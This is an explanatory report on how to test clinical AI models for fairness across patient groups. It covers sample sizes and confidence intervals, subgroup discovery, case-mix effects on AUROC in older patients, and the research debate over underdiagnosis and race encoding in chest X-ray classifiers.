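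The formula is unreliable when samples are very small or sensitivity is close to 0% or 100%. If a system finds all five ill patients in a group, the formula gives an interval from 100% to 100%, which wrongly implies that there is no uncertainty. The Wilson interval, which Bissoto and colleagues use for sensitivity, gives a more reasonable range of 57% to 100%. If the system finds 40 of 50 ill patients, the Wilson interval is 67% to 89%.

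A comparison between two groups is less precise than either figure alone. If sensitivity is 80% in one group and 70% in the other, with 50 ill patients in each, the interval for the 10-point gap runs from −7 to 27 points. To plan a test, researchers usually choose a sample size that gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of a given size, known as 80% power. The number of ill patients needed in each group is about

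(1.96 + 0.84)² × (*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

For sensitivities of 80% and 70%, this is 7.84 × 0.37 ÷ 0.01, or about 290 ill patients per group.

| Sensitivity in the two groups | Ill patients per group | Patients per group, 10% prevalence | Patients per group, 1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% and 60% | 80 | 800 | 8,000 |
| 80% and 70% | 290 | 2,900 | 29,000 |
| 80% and 75% | 1,090 | 10,900 | 109,000 |

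A hospital must see 58,000 patients to get 2,900 from a group that makes up 5% of its patients. If the larger group has so many ill patients that its sensitivity is known almost exactly, detecting a gap between 80% and 70% sensitivity takes only about 165 ill patients from the smaller group.

Sensitivity depends only on ill patients, so a tester measuring it can save effort by collecting data only on them. Several hospitals can also pool their cases. But if they use different thresholds, as the hospitals in the sepsis study did, a gap in the pooled data may only mean that one group goes more often to a hospital with a high threshold. The tester should compare groups within each hospital first and then combine the differences.

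### Reading a result of "no significant difference"

With 50 ill patients in each group, a test has about a 21% chance of detecting a true gap of 10 points. Finding no significant difference in a sample this small is therefore weak evidence that the system is fair.

The confidence interval for the gap is more informative than the measured gap alone. If a system flags 40 of 50 ill patients in each group, the measured gap is zero, but the interval extends almost 16 points in both directions, so sensitivity could be 15 points lower in one group. To show that a system is not much worse for a group, a hospital should first decide how large a gap it would tolerate, then check whether the interval excludes larger gaps. If sensitivity is really 80% in both groups, a test needs about 250 ill patients per group to have an 80% chance of ruling out a deficit of 10 points.

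Small samples can also exaggerate gaps. With 50 ill patients per group, a measured gap usually has to be about 17 points to be statistically significant. If the true gap is 10 points, nearly every significant result will overstate it, and a later, larger test will probably find a smaller gap even if the system has not improved.

*Reporting of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* notes that researchers usually report a fairness metric as a single figure, without an interval to show its uncertainty.

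### Many groups and overlapping groups

Testing more groups makes false findings more likely. If a system works equally well for everyone, and a tester makes 20 independent comparisons at the usual 5% significance level, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look significant. The Bonferroni correction reduces this risk by dividing the significance level by the number of comparisons. With 20 comparisons, a result counts as significant only if its *p*-value is below 0.0025.

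The correction makes real gaps harder to find. With it, detecting a gap between 80% and 70% takes about 550 ill patients per group instead of 290. A looser method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, limits the expected share of false findings among significant results. It suits a first search for problems, when a false alarm leads only to a further check and a missed gap may harm patients.

Overlapping groups make both problems worse. Separate tests by sex and by race can miss a gap for Black women, so testers also need to check combinations. But two sexes, four age bands, five ethnic groups and three types of insurance make 120 combinations. In a test set of 10,000 patients with 10% prevalence, each combination would contain about eight ill patients on average. If the system flagged six of eight, the Wilson interval for sensitivity would run from 41% to 93%.

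Testers can limit comparisons by choosing a few combinations in advance, for clinical reasons or because patients have raised concerns. They can also use a statistical model that pulls the estimates for small groups towards the average, most strongly for those with the fewest patients. This reduces extreme results due to chance. However, it can make a small group that the system serves badly look close to average, so the raw counts should appear alongside the adjusted figures.

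### Searching for groups nobody named

Some patients may share an unrecorded feature that makes the system fail. Subgroup discovery looks for these patients by grouping cases with a clustering algorithm instead of by recorded characteristics. Bissoto and colleagues tested this on 223,228 chest X-rays from a public collection, using a model they had trained to detect an enlarged heart.

They ran each image through CLIP, a general image model, which turned it into a list of numbers describing its appearance. A clustering algorithm then used these numbers and the heart model's predictions to sort the images into 15 groups. To avoid finding groups that looked bad only by chance, they defined the groups using one set of images and measured performance on another set of 22,281. For example, if a model has a sensitivity of 80% for everyone, and a tester randomly splits 1,000 ill patients into 100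 groups of ten, about three groups will have a measured sensitivity of 50% or less by chance.

Sensitivity ranged from 10% to 98% across the discovered groups, compared with 39% to 60% across groups based on recorded characteristics. In 7 of the 15 discovered groups, sensitivity differed significantly from that of the remaining patients after a Bonferroni correction. Bissoto and colleagues conclude that the method exposes gaps that ordinary testing misses.

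The comparison favours subgroup discovery, however, because the algorithm used the heart model's predictions to form the groups. Separating patients with high scores from those with low scores will produce one group in which the model flags nearly everybody and another in which it flags almost nobody. One discovered group, defined by its members' high scores, had a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 2%. It is useful to know that the model's alarms carry almost no information in that group, but this does not show that the model treats a particular kind of patient differently.

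Bissoto and colleagues also described each group by the recorded characteristics that were unusually common in it. The group with 10% sensitivity contained many men with a high body mass index, and the researchers suggest that doctors could assess such patients themselves instead of relying on the model. But the model's sensitivity was 47% for patients with a body mass index above 40, the same as for all patients, and 48% for men. The low sensitivity seems to be limited to a particular set of images, so if all men with a high body mass index were referred to a doctor, they might include many for whom the model works as well as usual.

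The groups also depend on the software that describes the images. When the researchers replaced CLIP with a version trained on biomedical images, the gaps were similar in size but the groups were different. The new groups included one of older patients, for whom sensitivity was 17%, and the link with body mass index disappeared. With both versions, the researchers could not explain some groups by any recorded characteristic.

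The researchers got a stronger result when they knew the answer in advance. They added two artificial marks to the X-rays, a vertical line and a hospital tag, and made both more common in images of ill patients. The algorithm separated all four combinations of the marks without information about either. Comparing groups by only one mark revealed a gap but not the larger one that the two marks caused together. This shows that subgroup discovery can work, although the marks were designed to have a strong effect and real causes may be subtler.

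A discovered group is therefore best used as a starting point for further testing. A radiologist can look for a feature that the group's images share, as the researchers did when they noticed pacemakers in one of the worst-performing groups. The tester can then record that feature for new patients and test it like any other characteristic.

### Rare findings on chest X-rays

Small numbers cause the most trouble when both the disease and the group are rare. Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Who Gets Missed in the Tail?* with two collections of chest X-rays. The test set of the smaller collection, VinDr-CXR, had 1,500 images, in which the five rarest findings appeared 56 times in total, between 3 and 19 times each.

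The researchers trained a model to give more weight to rare findings in small groups, lowered its decision thresholds for rare findings, and compared it with a standard model. The number of missed cases can be calculated from the rates they published.

| Finding | Cases in the test set | Missed by the standard model | Missed after the changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calcification | 19 | 17 | 3 |
| Interstitial lung disease | 16 | 6 | 0 |
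| Consolidation | 11 | 9 | 1 |
| Pneumothorax | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Atelectasis | 3 | 2 | 2 |

Total misses fell from 38 of 56 to 9, a large improvement even for such a small test. But the headline figure from Pham and colleagues, a fall in the false negative rate from 66.5% to 26.9%, is an average of the five rates, so it gives the three patients with atelectasis (a partial collapse of the lung) as much weight as the 19 with calcification. If the model had found one more of those three, the average would have been almost 7 points lower.

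The confidence interval for the 26.9% runs from 8% to 40%. The researchers calculated it with a bootstrap, which draws many random samples from the test set, with repeats, and records how much the result varies. This method can underestimate uncertainty in tiny groups. The changed model missed none of the 16 cases of interstitial lung disease, so every random sample also shows no misses. A Wilson interval would extend to a false negative rate of 19%.

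The results by sex and age are harder to interpret. After the changes, the false negative rate was 15.7% for the worse-served sex and 13.3% for the worst-served age group. Both are lower than the average for all patients, although the worst group normally cannot do better than the average. Missing data probably explain much of this. Only 49% of the test images had usable information on sex, and 69% had no age, so many missed cases may belong to patients who are in neither comparison. Averaging across findings with different numbers of patients may also contribute. The interval for the worst age group runs from 0% to 50%. Data on race and insurance were not available.

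The larger collection, MIMIC-CXR, had 78,946 test images and between 48 and 454 cases of each rare finding. The false negative rate was much higher there, and changing the thresholds alone reduced it from 86.6% to 74.1% overall and from 94.5% to 88.0% for the worst-served racial group. These more reliable figures suggest that the small test set made the remedy look better than it would be elsewhere, although the two collections also differ in their patients and labels. False alarms increased, as the number of rare findings flagged per 100 images rose from 6.4 to 19.3.

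Developers can add synthetic images of rare findings to the training data, but they still need real patients to test the model. Atelectasis appeared in 0.2% of the VinDr test images. At that rate, detecting a gap in sensitivity between women and men of 80% versus 70% would take 145,000 images of each sex, or 290,000 in total, more than the whole collection Bissoto and colleagues used.

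## Older patients and the effect of case mix

Models that predict events from health records often have a lower AUROC in older patients. Najafi, Fu and colleagues (2026) built a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital within 30 days of discharge, and tested it on 85,040 admissions to one US hospital (*Knowledge-Enriched Structured EHR Features for 30-Day Hospital Readmission Prediction on MIMIC-IV*).

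| Age | Readmitted within 30 days | AUROC (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 19.2% | 0.79 (0.78–0.80) |
| 40–54 | 22.1% | 0.75 (0.74–0.76) |
| 55–64 | 21.4% | 0.73 (0.72–0.74) |
| 65–74 | 20.1% | 0.72 (0.71–0.73) |
| 75–84 | 18.8% | 0.67 (0.66–0.69) |
| 85 and over | 16.4% | 0.67 (0.65–0.69) |

The intervals are too narrow for chance to explain the decline. *The digital divide in cardiovascular care* cites a similar decline in AUROC for models that predict heart failure, from 0.80 in younger patients to 0.66 in older ones, and attributes it to "algorithmic bias". Bias may be the cause, but a lower AUROC does not establish this, because AUROC depends on the patients as well as on the model.

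### How an accurate model can have a lower AUROC

Case mix is the spread of severity, other illnesses and risk among a group's patients. A model can easily tell ill patients from healthy ones if some patients have almost no risk and others have a high risk. This is much harder if everyone's risk is moderate.

Suppose a model sorts 1,000 younger and 1,000 older patients into halves by risk, and every estimate is exactly right.

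| | Risk | Ill | Healthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger, lower half | 2% | 10 | 490 |
| Younger, upper half | 30% | 150 | 350 |
| Older, lower half | 20% | 100 | 400 |
| Older, upper half | 40% | 200 | 300 |

The AUROC is the share of pairs of one ill and one healthy patient that the model ranks correctly, with ties counted as half. The younger group has 160 × 840 = 134,400 such pairs. The model ranks 73,500 correctly and ties 57,400, so the AUROC is (73,500 + 28,700) ÷ 134,400, or 0.76. In the older group, the model ranks 80,000 of 210,000 pairs correctly and ties 100,000, so the AUROC is 0.62.

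The model is perfectly calibrated in both groups. But younger patients in the upper half of predicted risk are 15 times as likely to be ill as younger patients in the lower half, while the ratio for older patients is only two.

Nieboer, van der Ploeg and Steyerberg (2016), in *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models*, showed the same effect with simulated patients. When they made the patients more alike but left the link between the predictor and the disease unchanged, the AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.88. In another simulation they made the patients more varied and weakened the link. The AUROC stayed at 0.92, although a correct model would have reached 0.96. AUROCs can therefore differ between groups when the model is correct for both, or match when it is wrong for one.

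More data would not remove the problem, because even a model that predicts as well as its inputs allow in every group will not generally perform equally well across groups (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025, *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*).

### Telling case mix from a faulty model

Calibration is the simplest check. Suppose the model had given the two halves of the older group risks of 10% and 50%, when the true risks were 20% and 40%. Its AUROC would still be 0.62, because AUROC depends only on how the scores rank patients, and its average prediction would still be correct at 30%. Only comparing predicted and observed risk at each risk level, among older patients alone, would reveal the error.

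Nieboer and colleagues recommend comparing a model's AUROC in a given group with a benchmark, the AUROC it would have there if its risk estimates were correct. To calculate the benchmark, the tester randomly labels each patient "ill" or "healthy", using the predicted risk as the probability of "ill", and computes the AUROC against those labels. The tester repeats this at least 100 times. The faulty model's observed AUROC of 0.62 is 0.12 below its benchmark of 0.74, while the sound model's observed AUROC equals its benchmark of 0.62.

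The researchers also tried this on a model that predicts death within six months of a brain injury, which had an AUROC of 0.71 in the trial used to build it. In one later set of patients, the AUROC was 0.68 and the benchmark was 0.69, so case mix explained nearly all of the drop. In another, the AUROC was 0.69 and the benchmark was 0.77, which pointed to a fault in the model, even though the AUROC alone made it look slightly better there than in the first set.

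Net benefit also measures whether the model improves decisions. At a threshold of 25%, the model in the example flags the half of each group with the higher predicted risk. Without the model, the best simple policy would be to flag no younger patients and all older ones. The model adds 0.033 to the net benefit of that policy in each group, despite the difference in AUROC. At a threshold of 10%, it adds 0.044 for younger patients and nothing for older ones, because it flags all older patients, just as the simple policy would.

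A tester can also standardise the groups to a common case mix. Suppose a system detects 90% of cases in patients with no other illness and 70% in patients with several, whatever their age. If 80% of younger patients with the disease have no other illness but only 30% of older ones do, sensitivity is 86% in the younger group and 76% in the older. The tester then weights the younger patients to match the older group's mix, counting each one with no other illness as 0.375 of a patient and each one with several as 3.5. The younger group's sensitivity becomes 76%, so case mix accounts for the whole gap. If the older group's sensitivity had been 70%, case mix would have accounted for 10 of the 16 points. Pfohl and colleagues use a version of this method that weights the whole test population to match each group in turn.

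Standardising works only where the groups overlap in risk. In the example of the two halves, no younger patient has the same risk as any older one, so weighting by risk cannot make the groups comparable.

These checks do not show whether a better model was possible. Suppose a record of whether patients can walk unaided would split the older patients with a 20% risk into equal groups with risks of 5% and 35%, and those with a 40% risk into equal groups with risks of 20% and 60%. The AUROC for older patients would rise from 0.62 to 0.77, slightly above the younger group's. The original model was calibrated and matched its benchmark, but lacked information that mattered mainly for older people. *A dynamic risk score for early prediction of cardiogenic shock* (2023) suggests a similar explanation for an AUROC that fell from 0.86 in patients under 59 to 0.75 in those aged 80 or over. Older patients'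 other illnesses may have appeared only in doctors' notes, which the model did not use.

Standardising can also hide a fault in the model. The 70% sensitivity in patients with several illnesses might be low because the training data contained few such patients. Pfohl and colleagues warn that weighted comparisons cannot distinguish such a poor fit from a real difference in difficulty.

### Recent tests across age groups

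AD-CARE is an agent built on a language model. It uses specialised tools, such as one that measures the hippocampus on a brain scan, and follows diagnostic guidelines to classify a person's cognition as normal, mildly impaired or Alzheimer's dementia. Hou, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *AD-CARE*, tested it on 10,303 cases from six cohorts, and 84.9% of its diagnoses were correct. Across four age bands (under 65, 65–74, 75–84, and 85 and over), its accuracy, F1 score, sensitivity and specificity varied on average 28% to 51% less than those of general-purpose language models.

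These percentages show how much the gaps shrank but not how large they were, so a cut of a third could be from 12 points to 8 or from 3 points to 2. The evidence for the oldest band comes almost entirely from public research cohorts, since the oldest patients in the two hospital cohorts were 85 and 86. Hou and colleagues counted repeat visits by the same person as separate cases, and they acknowledge not accounting for other illnesses.

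Roller, Hahn and colleagues (2025), in *One Size Fits None*, analysed three models in more detail. A model that predicts death in intensive care had an AUROC of 0.86 for patients over 75 and 0.89 for all patients. A model that predicts failure of a transplanted kidney within 360 days had an AUROC of 0.93 in older patients and 0.96 in younger ones. The researchers suggest that predictions were less reliable for older patients because doctors estimate kidney function from creatinine. Creatinine comes from muscle, so the estimate is less reliable in frail people who have lost muscle. This would be an error in the inputs rather than an effect of case mix.

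The third model used ambulance records to assign emergency patients to urgency categories. It identified 44% of patients over 85 who were in the second most urgent category, compared with 53% of patients of all ages. The rates for the most urgent category were similar, at 88% for patients over 85 and 86% for all patients. However, about 30% of the recorded categories were wrong, so the age differences may partly reflect how nurses sort older patients.

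In *Retrieval-Augmented Multimodal Language Model with Heterogeneous Evidence Integration for Clinical Prognosis*, Shafiq, Dang and colleagues (2026) tested a model that answers 1,443 yes-or-no questions about emergency patients, such as whether they will die within 24 hours. Its AUROC fell from 0.93 in patients under 40 to 0.87 in those aged 85 or over, while the share of "yes" outcomes rose from 27% to 60%. The researchers say this pattern is consistent with a difference in case mix but does not prove it.

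Calibration error also rose, from 0.10 to 0.17. The test set contained every "yes" record but only a sample of the "no" records, so outcomes were far more common in it than among real patients. The calibration figures therefore do not show how the model would perform in an emergency department, although such a rise would normally suggest a fault in the model.

Part of the decline in the readmission study may come from the label. Najafi and colleagues excluded patients who died in hospital, but apparently not those who died soon after leaving. A frail 88-year-old who died at home a week after discharge would count as "not readmitted", the same as a patient who recovered. Such deaths would be most common in the oldest age bands, and a model that correctly rated these patients as high risk would look wrong.

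### Imaging systems that do better in older patients

In breast imaging, by contrast, AI often performs better in older women. *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography* found that three AI systems all performed significantly better in women over 70 than in women aged 40 to 49. *Validation of a Dynamic Risk Prediction Model Incorporating Prior Mammograms* reported an AUROC of 0.80 in women over 50 and 0.76 in those aged 50 or younger. Breast density is a likely reason, because dense tissue can hide tumours and is more common in younger women. The risk prediction model's AUROC was also lower in women with dense breasts (0.77) than in others (0.80).

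Hospitals can still lose this advantage by setting the threshold using the wrong age group. In the mammography study, applying thresholds set using only women in their forties to the whole screening population raised the false positive rate by 130% to 232%, depending on the system, but raised cancer detection by only 19% to 36%.

Another way to allow for case mix is to compare a system with a doctor who reads the same images. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* did this and found no notable differences between the AI and the first human reader across age groups. The AI's sensitivity was generally higher than the reader's, particularly in women over 65.

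*Machine learning evaluation of pneumonia severity* compared nine models that score fluid in the lungs on chest X-rays. Eight agreed less well with the reference scores in patients aged 75–84, 85 and over, or both, than in those aged 50–64. The ninth, which won the competition the models were entered in, showed no such difference, so it was possible to score the older patients' images well. *Lack of children in public medical imaging data* found that, among children under 11, models trained on adult X-rays to detect an enlarged heart raised more false alarms the younger the child was.

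### Age bands and multiple illnesses

Many tests group everyone aged 65 and over together, which can hide a serious problem among the oldest. Suppose a system detects illness in 85 of 100 ill patients aged 65–74, 48 of 60 aged 75–84, and 10 of 20 aged 85 and over. Sensitivity for the whole group is 79%, although the system misses half of the ill patients aged 85 and over.

Dividing older patients into narrower age bands leaves few in the oldest band. Only 719 of the 6,356 patients in Shafiq and colleagues' age comparison were 85 or over, and only some of them would have any given disease. Detecting a moderate gap in sensitivity takes hundreds of patients with the disease in each group. US datasets released under the usual privacy standard must also combine everyone aged 90 or over into one group. Researchers choose different age cut-offs too, which makes results hard to pool. Roller and colleagues,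 for example, used 75 for deaths in intensive care and 85 for emergency patients.

Age bands also mix fit people with people who have several illnesses. *Blending Knowledge in Deep Recurrent Networks for Adverse Event Prediction* (2021) tested a model that predicts death within 30 days of leaving hospital, mostly on people who had Medicare because of their age. It grouped them by the Charlson index, a score that adds up a patient's serious illnesses. The AUROC was 0.82 for scores of 0 to 2, 0.74 for 3 to 5, and 0.69 for 6 or more. This gap is as wide as the one between the youngest and oldest patients in the readmission study. A hospital that tests by age alone could therefore miss the patients for whom its model performs worst and treat fit 80-year-olds as a problem group.

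### Age as a predictor and a protected characteristic

Age predicts many diseases, and a risk model without it would often be less accurate. But Section 1557 also prohibits discrimination by age. This makes age difficult to assess with a counterfactual test, which changes one detail of a case and checks whether the output changes. If a model recommends surgery less often when a patient's age is changed from 45 to 85, the difference may reflect a real surgical risk.

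*Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) dropped age from a test that used everyday scenarios, partly because the researchers could not separate legitimate uses of age from illegitimate ones. In one scenario, people as old as 100 applied to join the military, which US law does not allow at that age.

Tam and Chen (2025), in *MedVoiceBias*, tested the effect of age by changing only the patient's voice. They turned 170 written cases into speech with young and old voices, played them to six language models that accept audio, and asked whether the patient needed surgery. The largest gap was in the smallest model, Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, which recommended surgery in 85.3% of cases with young voices and 73.5% with old ones. When they asked it to name a likely disease before deciding, the gap reversed, to 23.7% with young voices and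 28.2% with old ones. Five of the six models still showed a significant age difference under that instruction.

The models were probably not reacting to age itself. Qwen2.5-Omni-3B could tell young from old speakers only 66% of the time. Speech recognition software also made more errors with the old voices (8.9% of words against 6.1%), so the models may have misheard some symptoms. Older patients would be worse off whether the cause was age or mishearing, but better speech recognition would fix only the mishearing. The models were also unstable in general, as Qwen2.5-Omni-3B recommended surgery in 97.6% of cases when it read them as text.

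A fairness test that accounts for frailty is better than one based on age alone. Tam and Chen note that doctors sometimes use age as a substitute for frailty when deciding on surgery. A tester could give the AI two patients with the same illnesses, mobility and test results, one aged 60 and one aged 85, after asking clinicians how much the recommendations should differ. Any larger difference in the AI's recommendations would need an explanation.

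### When case mix explains the gap

In the example with a 25% threshold, the model misses 100 of the 300 ill older patients and 10 of the 160 ill younger ones. An ill older patient is about five times as likely to be missed, even though every risk estimate is correct.

This result has a reasonable defence. Flagging the lower-risk half of the older group would find 100 more cases but raise 400 false alarms. That is four false alarms per case, and a 25% threshold allows at most three. By not flagging these patients, the hospital treats them as it treats anyone else with a 20% risk.

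The defence assumes that the risk estimates are as good as they could reasonably be. If the model cannot distinguish between older patients only because nobody recorded their mobility or memory, the hospital could start recording them. The differences in health that make up case mix can also have unjust causes, such as poverty or poor access to care earlier in life. Pfohl and colleagues leave open whether and when an evaluation should adjust for such differences, and no statistical method can settle that question.

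A hospital that accepts the gap can still warn its doctors about it. Roller and colleagues want models to come with something like the leaflet in a packet of medicine, listing how well they work for each group. In this example, doctors would read in the leaflet that one in 50 unflagged younger patients is ill, compared with one in five unflagged older patients.

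## Why chest X-ray models miss disease more often in some groups

Case mix, faulty labels and small samples can each cause a gap between groups, so measuring a gap does not show what caused it. Researchers have debated the causes most thoroughly for chest X-rays. The debate began when Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) reported in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* that image classifiers wrongly labelled ill patients as healthy more often in groups that already tend to receive worse care.

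The researchers used three public collections: 371,858 images from a Boston hospital (MIMIC-CXR), 223,648 from Stanford Hospital (CheXpert), and 112,120 from the research hospital of the US National Institutes of Health (ChestX-ray14). They trained a standard classifier on each collection and on all three together, giving it the images but no other information about the patients. The classifier predicted individual diseases and a "no finding" label, which meant that the image showed none of the listed diseases.

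The underdiagnosis rate was the share of images with disease that the model missed by labelling them "no finding". The paper calls this a false positive rate because it counts "no finding" as the positive result. The same threshold applied to all groups.

Only the Boston images came with data on race and insurance. In those images, the model missed disease more often in female patients, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and people with Medicaid, the US insurance programme for people on low incomes. It missed disease more often in Hispanic women than in White women, and most often in patients under 20 who were female, Black or on Medicaid. In ChestX-ray14, the model missed disease most often in men and in patients over 80. That collection has few patients over 80, and the hospital it comes from admits only people whose illness its institutes are studying.

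The groups with more missed disease generally had fewer false alarms. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues took this as a sign of selective underdiagnosis, because a model that was simply less accurate in a group would make more errors of both kinds. But a threshold that is too high for a group's scores produces the same pattern, because fewer of its patients, ill or healthy, reach it.

### Prevalence and labels

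Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022), in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis by machine learning*, objected that the groups had different rates of illness. In the Stanford collection, 7% to 9% of images of women over 40 had no finding, depending on race. For women under 40, the figures were 14% for Asian, 15% for White and 21% for Black women.

If a model is calibrated, a group with less disease gets lower scores on average, so a larger share of its ill patients will usually fall below a shared threshold. *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* (2022) reports results consistent with this explanation. On the Boston images, a standard model missed disease more often in Black patients than in White patients at a fixed threshold, but neither AUROC nor calibration error differed significantly between the two groups.

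Bernhardt and colleagues think developers can correct gaps of this kind, for example by adjusting thresholds, because the disease looks the same in every group. Mislabelling is harder to correct. If doctors underdiagnose a group, the same X-ray pattern is labelled as disease in one group and "no finding" in another, and relabelling the images may be the only remedy. The test labels would contain the same errors, because Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues split each collection at random into training and test images. Testing could then miss a real gap or show one that doesn't exist.

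In the earlier example, doctors diagnosed 90 of 100 ill patients in group A but only 60 of 100 in group B. A perfect model would have a measured false positive rate of 1.1% in group A and 4.3% in group B, because the undiagnosed patients it flags count as false alarms. It would therefore seem to raise more false alarms in the underdiagnosed group, whereas the underserved groups in the 2021 study had fewer. Missed diagnoses would not make an accurate model look like the ones in that study, although they could have taught those models to give some groups low scores.

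The labels also contain other kinds of errors because software extracted them from radiologists' written reports. When researchers compared some of the Stanford labels with radiologists' annotations, the F1 score for "no finding" was only 0.76. AuntMinnie's *NLPs show age bias when annotating chest x-rays* reports that a test of four such tools against three radiologists found age bias.

Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues published a single reply in *Nature Medicine* to both this letter and another on confounding. They had already accepted in their original paper that the labels might contain doctors' biases and that the labelling software could add its own, but they did not accept that prevalence excuses the gap. If a model misses more disease in Black patients because they are less often ill, ill Black patients are still worse off. Both groups of researchers can be right, because Bernhardt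 and colleagues were arguing about the cause of the gap and Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues about its effect.

### Confounding by view, age and hospital

A confounder is a factor that differs between groups and also affects the errors. In the other letter, *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias*, Mukherjee, Shen and Liu (2022) argued that researchers must account for confounders before attributing a difference to the group itself.

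One likely confounder is the X-ray view. Patients who can stand usually have an X-ray taken from back to front, while staff X-ray patients in bed from front to back. Suppose a model detects 90% of disease on bedside images and 60% on standing ones, whatever the patient's race. If 70% of ill White patients and 40% of ill Black patients have bedside images, sensitivity is 81% for White patients and 72% for Black patients. Setting a separate threshold for each view, so that sensitivity is 80% in both, removes the gap without using race. Lotter reduced the gap in missed disease between racial groups by using view-specific thresholds on real X-rays, as Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) describe in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*.

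Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, examined the role of age and disease prevalence. They drew new test sets from the Boston and Stanford images so that the racial groups were equal in size and had similar ages and rates of disease. The table gives the Boston results.

| Group | Disease labelled "no finding", original test set | Same, resampled | False alarms, original test set | Same, resampled |
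|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 19% | 20% | 25% | 26% |
| Asian | 17% | 19% | 26% | 27% |
| Black | 25% | 21% | 20% | 23% |

The gap in missed disease between Black and White patients fell from 6 points to 1, and in the Stanford images it fell from 3 points to zero.

The researchers also tested each model on the other hospital's images. The model trained at Stanford missed disease in 25% of Black patients' images and 19% of White patients' images from Boston, the same rates as the Boston model. This suggests that the gap comes from the test patients rather than from what a model learned at one hospital. It is weaker evidence against bias that both image collections share, which is possible because the same kind of software labelled both.

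Resampling did not remove every gap. At Stanford, the models still missed 28% of pleural effusions (fluid around the lungs) in Black patients and 22% in White patients. In Boston, they missed 20% and 15%. Matching the groups on recorded disease also cannot supply diagnoses that doctors never made.

### How a model can tell a patient's race

Models can recognise race from an X-ray, so those trained to detect disease might also use race in their predictions. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (2022), Gichoya and co-authors trained classifiers to predict patients' self-reported race and tested them on images from other hospitals. On chest X-rays, the AUROC ranged from 0.91 to 0.98. Classifiers could also tell Black from White patients on X-rays of the neck (0.91) and hand (0.87) and, less well, on mammograms (0.81).

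Models can recognise a patient's race from medical images, which radiologists do not appear able to do, and researchers have not established which features the models rely on. The review *Possible Bias in Supervised Deep Learning Algorithms for CT Lung Nodule Detection* notes that age and tissue density do not explain this ability, and that models can recognise race even in images so degraded that experts could not identify them as medical images.

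In shortcut learning, a model relies on features, called shortcuts, that predict the label in the training data but are not signs of the disease. CLP Magazine describes models for detecting COVID-19 on chest X-rays that relied on text markers and patient positioning. Race could also be a shortcut. If Black patients in the training data have fewer recorded findings, a model that recognises race can improve its predictions on average by lowering every Black patient's score.

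Some shortcuts can be detected before anyone trains a diagnostic model. In *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (2025), researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the FDA present G-AUDIT, which ranks each recorded attribute by its utility and detectability. The earlier *Data AUDIT* (2023) defines utility as how much information the attribute gives about the label. Detectability is how well a model can recognise the attribute from the image or text. An attribute that scores high on both is a likely shortcut.

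Suppose half the photographs in a skin cancer collection contain a ruler, and 60% of those show a malignant lesion, compared with 10% of the rest. Knowing whether a photograph contains a ruler then removes about 23% of the uncertainty about the diagnosis, and a model can easily detect a ruler. If the camera's serial number were equally informative but left no trace in the image, the risk of a model relying on it would be low.

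According to The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training*, G-AUDIT ranked image height, image width and year of collection as the riskiest attributes in a collection of images. In a set of health record texts, clinical specialty was the riskiest, ahead of sex and race for several tasks. A fairness test limited to protected characteristics would have missed these risks. But G-AUDIT can only rank recorded attributes, and a high rank does not prove that a model will use the attribute.

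### Encoding race, using it and harming patients

A model *encodes* race if another classifier can predict race from its internal features. It *uses* race if its disease scores depend on that information. It *harms* a group if patients in the group get worse results because of the model. Evidence for one of these claims is often presented as evidence for another.

To test whether a trained disease model encodes race, researchers freeze it, replace its last layer and train the new layer to predict race. Yang and co-authors used this method for age, race and sex in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (2024) and found that models for chest X-rays, eye images and skin images all contained substantial information about the three attributes. *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* compared a standard model with a foundation model, a large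 network that developers adapt to many tasks. Across 127,118 X-rays, the foundation model's features differed more by sex and race than the standard model's did.

Glocker and colleagues argue that this test can find race in a model's features without showing that the model uses it. Suppose a model's last layer receives two numbers for each patient and adds them to get the disease score. A Black patient has the numbers 3 and 1, and a White patient has 1 and 3. A classifier could identify each patient's race from the difference between the numbers, but both patients get a disease score of 4. Failing to find race in the features, however, would show that the model does not use it.

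Shortcut testing tries to determine whether a model's fairness gap comes from using a patient attribute as a shortcut. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, by Brown and co-authors, defines shortcut learning as a correlation between how strongly a model encodes an attribute and how large its fairness gap is. The researchers give the model a second task, predicting the attribute, and use it to create versions with stronger or weaker encoding. If the gap grows as the encoding gets stronger, the attribute is probably acting as a shortcut, but if the gap stays the same, it probably has another cause.

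Comparing models that differ in other ways gives weaker evidence. Lab Manager reports that among models trained on the Boston X-rays, accuracy at predicting demographics was significantly correlated with the size of the fairness gap. Something else, such as the models' general sensitivity to detail, could have caused both. Automatic shortcut detectors can also mislead. *ShortKit-ML* applied 13 of them to chest X-ray models, and three always reported a shortcut in test data that contained none.

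Using information about a patient's group need not cause harm. The UK Biobank diabetes model, for example, helped Asian people more when it included ethnicity. A model can also harm a group without using any information about it, such as by failing to recognise a form of disease that is common in that group.

### Comparing groups within one hospital

Lotfinia and colleagues tested whether racial gaps arise because models rank patients less well in some groups, or because one threshold does not suit every group's scores. They fitted a simple classifier for each of 13 findings to each of nine public image encoders, which are networks that turn an image into a list of numbers. This produced 117 models. They gave each model one threshold, set to detect 80% of cases in a separate set of images, and compared racial groups within each hospital.

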